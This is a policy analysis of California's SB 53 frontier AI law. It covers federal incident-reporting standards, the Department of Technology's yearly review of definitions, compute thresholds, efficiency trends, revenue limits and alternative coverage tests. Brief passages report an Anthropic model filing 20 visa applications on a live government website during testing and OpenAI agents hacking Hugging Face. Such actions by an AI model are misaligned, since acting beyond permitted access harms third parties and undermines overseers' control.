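A week before the guidance appeared, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic had reported to the government that one of its models filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website during testing. The task force called disclosure a mandatory national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

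Companies must disclose incidents "immediately", which is stricter than any deadline in SB 53. But the demand is otherwise too vague to compare with California's rule, and a statement to a news outlet is at best a doubtful guidance document. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the task force, has said the government could use export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, but that threat doesn't supply the missing details.

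The task force has also put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A published process with that scope could include the human-caused incidents that the October guidance leaves out. If it also had clear deadlines and applied to every frontier developer, it would be a better candidate than anything available now.

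Several other federal documents are further from qualifying. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework is for testing rather than incident reporting, and California's rules on regulations would make it hard for OES to adopt a document that the public cannot read. An industry accord that the White House unveiled on September 29 (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*) raises the same doubt as CAISI's agreements because it is a deal with companies. Pending bills such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) cannot count until they become law, nor can the proposed federal disclosure standard until an agency adopts it.

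### Why only federal rules can qualify

OES may designate only "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents", so it cannot designate another state's law, the European Union's code of practice or an industry standard, however strict they are.

The Legislature seems to have deliberately left international standards out of the incident reporting provision, since it included them elsewhere in SB 53. Large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. CDT must consider international standards in its yearly review of definitions.

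OES cannot accept a report to New York or the EU in place of one to California, which can produce odd results. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York's frontier AI law by reporting an incident on the third day must still report it to OES if it is also a critical safety incident in California. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face breach. California's reporting system did not pick up that event.

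Rules from these sources could qualify only if the federal government adopted them. For instance, if NIST issued an industry group's reporting standard as its own guidance, OES could consider the NIST document. That document would have to meet the same two conditions as any other federal standard.

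## How the yearly review of definitions works and who can change them

SB 53's second adaptive clause requires CDT to review three definitions every year that determine who must comply with the law. CDT, unlike OES, can only give advice, but a change to these definitions could have much broader effects than a federal standard for incident reporting. Redefining "frontier model", for instance, would also change which companies must publish transparency reports and safety frameworks.

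### What CDT must do each year

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, CDT must assess recent evidence and developments relevant to the act's purposes. It must then send the Legislature a report recommending whether and how to update the three definitions, even if it concludes that nothing needs to change. The definitions should reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, according to Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

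The law also sets an aim for each definition. The last column of the table gives hypothetical cases in which the current test would fail to meet that aim.

| Definition | Present test | Aim set by the law | How the test could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development | A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations matches the best models but stays out |
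| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Cover developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier | A company that trained one frontier model years ago and then stopped stays in |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue last year, with affiliates | Cover well-resourced frontier developers | A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $30 million in revenue stays out |

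CDT can recommend new kinds of tests as well as new numbers. In its September analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that CDT could propose criteria based on what models can do. For the start-up in the table, CDT could suggest counting the money a company has raised or spends on training. However, the list of definitions is short and leaves out "foundation model", even though every frontier model must be one.

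The aim for frontier models is relative to the leading models of the time, which could lead CDT away from the act's concern with catastrophic risk. If the leading developers come to train their models with 10^28 operations, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be far behind the frontier. CDT could then reasonably recommend a higher threshold that excludes it, even though the model would be as capable as when it was new. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, treats this as part of the design, since more developers may cross a fixed threshold over time and the review can keep the law from covering companies it wasn't meant for.

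### The five considerations

The California Department of Technology (CDT) must consider five things. Some follow *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53. That report compared possible thresholds by how early a company can apply them, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can check them.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) must consider thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Although the EU act is not strictly an international standard, the Assembly committee expected CDT to consider rules from other jurisdictions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as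 a reporting threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The review considers input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, who will not all want the same thing. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that a revenue test would miss small companies with powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Start-ups that the test exempts from most of SB 53's duties would presumably prefer to keep it.

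A company should be able to tell, before it starts training or deploying a model, whether the law will treat it as a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. Compute is a good measure for this because a company has to plan how many chips it needs and for how long. Revenue is less predictable. A company that starts a training run in November 2026 and deploys the model in February 2027 might enter the large category in between, depending on its 2026 revenue.

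CDT should aim for definitions that are easy to apply. An annex to the EU act, by contrast, lets the regulator consider a model's number of parameters, the size of its data set, its training cost, its energy use, its benchmark results and its number of users. A definition that combined all of these might fit individual models better, but many companies would struggle to work out whether it covered them.

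Outsiders should be able to check whether the law applies to a developer. Anyone can look up a listed company's revenue, but developers often keep their training compute secret. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gave the example of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used, so neither regulators nor the companies that build on Qwen could tell whether the models had crossed the compute threshold.

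### Where the considerations conflict

None of the obvious tests does well on every count.

| Test | Tracks danger? | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Yes | Fairly | Only if the developer discloses it |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | More directly | No | No | Often, if they have access to the model |
| Developer's revenue | Poorly | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for listed companies |

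The sharpest conflict is between covering models according to how dangerous they are and letting developers know early whether a model is covered. Suppose CDT recommended covering every foundation model that can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. This test would match the Legislature's concern more closely than a count of operations does. But a developer could not apply it until the model existed, and the result might depend on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the dangerous behavior.

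CDT could combine a compute threshold with a capability test. The threshold would settle most cases before training, and the test would add finished models that fell below it but turned out to be dangerous. Companies above the threshold would know they were covered, but those below it would face some uncertainty, and the definition would be harder to apply.

Closing gaps in the compute test can also make it harder to check. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and training the student took 3 × 10^25, the student is below the threshold on its own but may be nearly as capable. A developer could keep the teacher for internal use, release only the student and publish no transparency report for either. Curl suggests that CDT may need to count the teacher's compute too, which would bring the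 student's total to 2.3 × 10^26. But outsiders would then need to know which teacher was used to train each student and how much compute each model took.

A rule that counts all the compute behind a model might cover too many companies. Curl worries that Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, and proposes limiting the term to companies with a substantial AI business. The current text may already prevent this, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and in this example Alibaba used nearly all of the compute. CDT could recommend that the law say this more plainly. A company could still release a very capable product built on someone else's model without becoming a frontier developer.

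Some of these conflicts would be easier to manage if each duty had its own test. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised the state's experts for recognizing that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. But SB 53 uses one definition of "frontier model" for transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company might be able to report an incident involving a smaller model at little cost, but redefining "frontier model" to include that model would extend the other duties to it too. To extend incident reporting alone, CDT would have to suggest a separate change to the act.

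The law does not rank the five considerations. It favors early and simple determinations only "if possible", so CDT could justify a more complicated definition that covered the right models.

### The duty to align with federal definitions

If the federal government adopts its own definition, CDT must align its recommendations with that definition "to the extent that it is consistent with the purposes of this chapter".

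Only a definition in a federal law or regulation triggers CDT's duty to align. CDT must consider thresholds in federal guidance but need not follow them. OES, by contrast, can designate federal guidance for incident reporting. When CDT aligns with a federal definition, it changes its advice but not California's own definition.

Suppose Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, California's current threshold, but CDT's evidence points to 5 × 10^25. CDT's recommendation should depend on what the evidence shows.

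If developers have found more efficient methods and now train some of the world's best models with 6 × 10^25 operations, the federal definition does not cover all models at the frontier. The law directs CDT to aim for a definition that covers them. CDT could therefore find that the federal threshold is inconsistent with the act's purposes and recommend a lower one.

The case is harder if models of that size are well behind the leading models but can still help someone build a biological weapon. Covering them would serve one of the act's purposes, reducing catastrophic risk, but CDT is instructed to define the frontier, and these models are behind it. The Legislature also declared in its findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed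 at that time". CDT's safest course would be to recommend keeping the 10^26 threshold and to warn the Legislature about the smaller models in the same report.

The findings don't prevent CDT from proposing the lower number, since any change it recommends would be additional legislation that the Legislature has to enact. But the proposal would still conflict with the aim that the law sets for the definition.

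The words "to the extent" also allow CDT to align only partly with the federal definition. It could use the federal compute threshold and method of counting operations, then add a capability test for smaller models. Companies would need only one compute calculation for both laws, and California could still cover models that the federal definition missed.

A company that thought a CDT recommendation departed too far from a federal definition would probably struggle to challenge it in court, because the recommendation does not change anyone's legal duties. The company would do better to complain to the Legislature, although this section does not require the Legislature to align its definitions with any others.

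### CDT's first review

As of early December 2026, CDT had asked for public comment but did not appear to have filed its first report. The entry in California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August and gives no end date for the yearly reporting requirement.

The comment form had a separate field for each of the three definitions, and the California Department of Technology (CDT) offered information sessions on how to use it. CDT may publish the responses with the commenters' names. Comments were due on June 1, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so commenters had no chance to explain what the hack meant for the definitions. CDT can still consider the hack because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

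CDT also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information in the form, and said it would review only input submitted through it. Section 22757.14 gives CDT no power to demand information from developers. CDT may therefore have to advise on a compute threshold without knowing how much compute the leading companies use.

The first report could have lasting effects. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

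CDT's report is separate from the recommendations that Newsom published on November 18, which the Government Operations Agency, CDT's parent agency, prepared under his executive order. Those recommendations propose new duties and powers, including mandatory safety standards and a state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators have not waited for CDT either. AB 1, introduced on December 7, would strengthen SB 53, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

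### From recommendation to law

If CDT recommends a change, a legislator has to put it in a bill and both houses have to pass it. The Governor can then sign or veto it. An ordinary bill that passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, though the Legislature can make a bill effective at once with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Legislature can also rewrite CDT's proposal, ignore it, or change a definition that CDT wanted to keep, and SB 53 sets no deadline for it to respond.

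Commentators sometimes overstate CDT's authority. Curl, for example, says it can update the definition of a frontier model, which it can't do.

### How the Attorney General lost the power to change a definition

Legislators had twice considered giving the executive branch the power to change definitions. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds by regulation, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*. Critics still feared that the bill would become obsolete because nobody could update the threshold to include other metrics, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

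The July 2025 version of SB 53 addressed that criticism. Its main category, "large developer", at first meant anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined the term (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2025). If there were no such regulations, the original definition would have stayed in force.

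The Attorney General would have had to weigh much the same five considerations that CDT weighs now, and could have covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly, but covering those developers would have required a new law. According to an Assembly floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the bill's sponsors defended the power by saying that the state's expert report had called for ways to revise thresholds and replace metrics over time.

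In September, legislators replaced the Attorney General's power with CDT's yearly report. The Assembly committee's analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" but gives no more specific reason. In the letter it quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups object to the revenue test, the penalties and the whistleblower rules, among other things, but not to the Attorney General's power. San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. That fits the committee's account but doesn't show who asked for this change.

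The record given to legislators was also confusing. The Assembly floor analysis and the one by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) both described CDT's new advisory role, but they also reprinted an older statement from Wiener's office that the bill let the Attorney General adjust its scope. A legislator who read only that statement would have thought the Attorney General still had that power.

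The amendments also dropped the duty to alert the Legislature to dangers from smaller or less advanced developers, and CDT has no equivalent duty. The Legislature acknowledged in the enacted findings that such dangers may arise, but the yearly review focuses on frontier AI, and SB 53 does not require any agency to watch for dangers from other developers.

### Who holds the power elsewhere

The EU gives its executive much more control. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. It does so through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to block a delegated act and can extend that period by another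 three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law without another vote on the statute.

The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. California has no equivalent power. If CDT found a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, it could describe the problem in its report, but the model would stay outside SB 53 until the Legislature changed the definition.

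*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When California legislators compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act in September 2025, the Assembly committee counted CDT's review as a source of flexibility that the New York bill lacked. New York has since amended its act and given rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. That office has more power than CDT has, but a general rulemaking power only lets an agency fill in the details of a statute. Only the state legislature can change the statute's definitions, unless it expressly delegates that power. The same is true of Illinois's 2026 law.

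### Does SB 53 lack "updateability"?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that "SB 53 lacks updateability" because an agency can only recommend changes to key definitions. The group wants an agency to have the power to adjust which models and developers the law covers, what safety frameworks must contain, and which incidents companies must report.

The criticism, however, is aimed at copying SB 53 into federal law. Congress can take years to update a statute even when most people agree that it should. The group accepts that California's Legislature, which passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, could probably update SB 53 if necessary. The criticism is therefore much weaker against California's own law.

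There are also good reasons to leave the definitions to legislators. The definitions determine which companies face civil penalties, and under the July version the Attorney General would have both set the definitions and sued for the penalties. Legislators can also adjust the duties when they change which companies are covered. If they lowered the compute threshold, for example, they could require a shorter transparency report from the newly covered companies, whereas the Attorney General could only have decided whether to cover them.

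But the Legislature may choose not to act even when it can. Companies that would fall under a wider definition have a strong incentive to lobby against it, and SB 53 doesn't require the Legislature even to hold a hearing on CDT's advice. Legislative control makes most sense for extending the law to new kinds of company, because that is a political choice. It is harder to justify for technical corrections, such as a better way of counting compute in distilled models. The July version made roughly this distinction by letting the Attorney General redefine the frontier but not extend the law beyond it, and the Legislature could still have overruled a bad regulation by passing a bill.

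## Whether a yearly review can keep the compute threshold current

The compute threshold will probably need frequent correction because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If CDT bases a new number on evidence from mid-2026, it can't ordinarily take effect before January 2028. In those 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a little over half on slower estimates of progress and by about four-fifths on faster ones.

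### What the 10^26 figure measures

The threshold counts arithmetic operations as a proxy for capability because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) cites the link between training compute and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models.

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can estimate the compute with a rule of thumb:

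training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula includes only these *active* parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × 200 billion × 40 trillion = 4.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that led to good results more likely. If this takes another 6 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the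 start, it was already a frontier developer when training began.

In this example, coverage could depend on whether reinforcement learning includes generating the model's attempts as well as training on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the company trains on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Without generation, the total is 9.3 × 10^25, below the threshold. The text archived by AGORA includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally means both steps, but CDT could recommend making that explicit.

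### Which models exceed the threshold

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two of its numerical estimates are above 10^26. They are for xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude figure is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, and some models, such as OpenAI's o3, have no numerical estimate.

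For some models, Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. If the GPT-4.5 estimate were too low by the same factor, training that model would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold.

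Published accounts of SB 53 also differ on whether any model exceeded the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that a few did, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings wrote that no current model did and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude too high to cover them. Brookings's claim is hard to reconcile with the estimate for Grok-3.

The leading models of 2026 very probably exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 was 235. These projections leave out models that companies never announce, which SB 53 can still cover.

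### How fast training becomes more efficient

According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found the same rate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), but they studied image classifiers trained between 2012 and 2019.

Language models seem to have improved faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

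A more recent experiment found a rate between these two. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, which means it halved every 13.2 months. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold, and they warn that better data may help large models less.

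If the compute needed halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer can match today's 10^26-level capability with 10^26 × 2^(−t/h) operations.

| Halving time | Estimate from | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Reason Foundation | 5.9 × 10^25 | 53 months |
| 13.2 months | Patel and Han | 5.3 × 10^25 | 44 months |
| 8 months | Ho and colleagues | 3.5 × 10^25 | 27 months |

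Progress may be even faster. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold gains a year at AI companies, which would halve the compute needed for a given capability every 3.6 months. He guesses that companies estimate this by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. CDT instead needs to know how much compute this year's methods need to match last year's model, and that saving may be smaller because some techniques help more in larger training runs.

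#### What the 2026 data add

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released data on how well 13 of the company's models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower number means better prediction.

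The evaluation group METR found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This means the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

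It doesn't follow that the halving time is now seven times shorter. Raschka would still like to see the results plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then scaled it up while applying two years of research at once (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*). If that is right, part of the jump won't recur. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, and that a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have affected the scores.

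The data therefore don't give CDT a new halving time. But 16 months was already slow for language models, and relying on that rate now would be risky. OpenAI could help by telling CDT how much compute each of the 13 models took, since CDT can't demand the figures.

### What the legislative delay costs

Suppose CDT's evidence dates from July 1, 2026, a month after public comments closed. CDT reports in January 2027, the Legislature passes a bill that autumn, and the new threshold takes effect on January 1, 2028. The table gives the compute needed on that date to do what took 10^26 operations in July 2026.

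| Time since the evidence | What happens | With 16-month halving | With 8-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | Governor signs an urgency bill in autumn 2027 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 18 months | An ordinary bill takes effect | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 30 months | The next year's revision takes effect | 2.7 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 |

An urgency clause, which gives a bill immediate effect, saves only about three months if the Legislature keeps to its usual timetable. The clause would help more if legislators passed the bill early. If the Governor signed it on April 1, 2027, the evidence would be nine months old, and the compute needed would have fallen to 6.8 × 10^25 or 4.6 × 10^25, depending on the rate. But a little over a third of the members in either house could block an urgency bill. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* also warns that premature rules can entrench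 ineffective policies.

Even if the Legislature enacted CDT's advice every year, each threshold would rest on evidence that was 18 months old when it took effect and 30 months old when the next one replaced it. CDT could offset this delay by recommending a threshold for the period when it will apply. For mid-2028, two years after the evidence, the threshold would be 3.5 × 10^25 with a 16-month halving time or 1.3 × 10^25 with an 8-month one. CDT could also propose a schedule that lowers the threshold every January, so companies would know future thresholds well before they trained a model. A schedule based on the wrong rate would still cover too many models or too few, but the Legislature could correct it less often than it would have to update a fixed threshold.

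This assumes that the threshold should follow capability. If it should follow the largest training runs instead, it needs to rise. In Epoch AI's median scenario, those runs grow 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in 18 months. Over those 18 months, a threshold of 10^26 would rise to about 10^27 if it kept pace with the largest runs, but would fall to between 2.1 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^25 if it followed capability. CDT therefore has to choose between these aims before it can decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

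### Capable models below the line

The most obvious way for a capable model to stay below the threshold is efficient training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold even though CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That finding concerns weak safeguards rather than superior capability, but it shows that a model can pose serious risks without a large training run.

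Distillation can also keep a capable model below the compute threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. That provision could miss a distilled model, which can be new rather than fine-tuned and may take far less compute than that.

SB 53's threshold also excludes the compute a model uses when answering. The model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If a user has it generate 100 million tokens to work on a hard problem, it uses 100,000 times as many operations. If the developer later trains the model on those answers, however, the compute used for that training does count.

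Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models spend more compute on their answers. It saw no acceleration on one coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no external tools. This fits the idea that extra compute at the time of answering matters, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects easily. SB 53's threshold already counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

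### Weaker models above the line

A fixed threshold also keeps older models covered after newer ones have overtaken them. Grok-3 came out in February 2025. If the compute needed to match it halves every 16 months, a developer would need about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in December 2026, and SB 53 would cover both models. If it halves every 8 months, the developer would need only about 6.8 × 10^25, and SB 53 would cover Grok-3 but not the equally capable new model.

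Covering too many models usually does less harm than covering too few. An old model that its developer doesn't change needs no new transparency report, so covering it creates little extra work. But if the law doesn't cover a dangerous new model, the state may never receive an incident report about it.

### The revenue limit

The $500 million revenue limit is a poor measure of whether a developer can afford to train a dangerous model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. Newer chips should make it cheaper.

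A laboratory can raise that money without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. At the price above, that sum would pay for about 21 runs of 10^26 operations. If a company in this position trained a frontier model, it would still be exempt from the duties and civil penalties that apply only to large frontier developers.

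The revenue limit also takes effect slowly when a laboratory starts selling its models. Suppose a company has $60 million in revenue in 2026 and triples it every year. It earns $180 million in 2027 and $540 million in 2028, so it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2029. If its training runs grow at the 4.6-fold yearly rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, its largest run in 2028 would be about 21 times the size of its largest in 2026, and the company would still be exempt from the heavier duties.

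The revenue limit can also apply to the wrong company. A retailer with $600 million in revenue that trained a single frontier model would be a large frontier developer, while a laboratory with billions to spend on AI but little revenue would not.

### Other tests CDT could recommend

CDT could recommend a lower number, a different measure or a combination of tests. The table compares the main options using the review's criteria on early notice, simplicity and outside checking.

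| Test | Main advantage | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Covers more efficiently trained models | Yes | Fairly | Only if the developer discloses compute |
| Dangerous capabilities | Can cover efficient and distilled models | No | No | Only with access to the model |
| Pretraining loss | Reflects better training methods | Roughly | No | Not with current data |
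| Spending on AI research and development | Catches well-funded laboratories | Mostly | Fairly | For some listed companies |
| Compute and capabilities together | Limits how many models need testing | In most cases | Less so | Partly |

#### A lower number

AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25, which would match the EU's and keep the present way of counting compute. The lower threshold would have covered about 30 more models on Epoch AI's list, including the original GPT-4 from 2023, but still not DeepSeek-V3.

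How long the lower number would last depends on the halving time. With a 16-month halving time, developers would need 53 months from July 2026 to match that date's 10^26-level capability with 10^25 operations. With an 8-month halving time, they would need 27 months. An ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, 18 months into that period, so the lower number would start missing new models with that capability within about nine months of taking effect.

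#### Capability triggers

A test of dangerous capabilities fits the law's purpose better than a count of operations, but it is difficult to run. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model's result may depend on how much compute the evaluators let it use for each answer.

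Outside checks can be difficult even when a company cooperates. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Disputes over such evidence would be harder to avoid if the trigger decided whether a company faced penalties.

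#### Pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. A threshold based on it would reflect improvements when developers trained better models with the same compute, and companies can roughly predict a model's loss before training it. But perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

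In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A company could stay within the limit while putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because developers use different tokens and test data. OpenAI's test text is its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. California would need a common secret test before it could use loss in a legal definition, and even then it would do better to keep counting reinforcement learning compute too.

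#### Spending on research and development

A spending test suits the aim of covering well-resourced developers better than a revenue test does. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. California could add a similar test for large frontier developers, so that either high revenue or high AI spending would qualify a developer.

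Companies know last year's spending in January, just as they know their revenue. Outsiders would find spending harder to check, because private companies rarely publish it and large technology companies don't always report AI separately from other research. CDT would also have to say whether salaries, failed experiments and rented chips count. These problems are manageable, and a spending test would close the clearest gap in the revenue limit.

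A spending test would suit the frontier-model definition less well. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys a larger training run, so a fixed dollar threshold would exclude increasingly powerful models.

#### Several tests together

A law's coverage depends as much on how its tests are combined as on the thresholds themselves. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, so adding the cost test could only reduce coverage. New York's RAISE Act, as Reason Foundation described it in 2025, also used training costs, but it covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build.

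If CDT combined the compute threshold with a capability test, it could limit the test to models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list has about 30 models in that range, though some lack numerical estimates, so the number to test would have been manageable in mid-2025. Only developers of models in that range would have to wait for test results, but the law would still not cover efficient models below 10^25. CDT could remove the lower limit to include them, but then even small developers might have to test their models to find out whether the law applied.

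## Changes to definitions made outside the yearly review

CDT's yearly review leaves out "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", the two definitions that determine what companies must assess and report. No agency has a duty to tell the Legislature when either of these terms needs changing.

Changing the definition of "catastrophic risk" would have a wider effect than changing "critical safety incident", which would mainly affect incident reporting. Safety frameworks and internal-use summaries deal with catastrophic risk, and the term is also part of two of the four kinds of critical safety incident. If the Legislature lowered the damage figure from $1 billion to $100 million, large frontier developers would have to plan for smaller disasters, and every frontier developer would have to report them.

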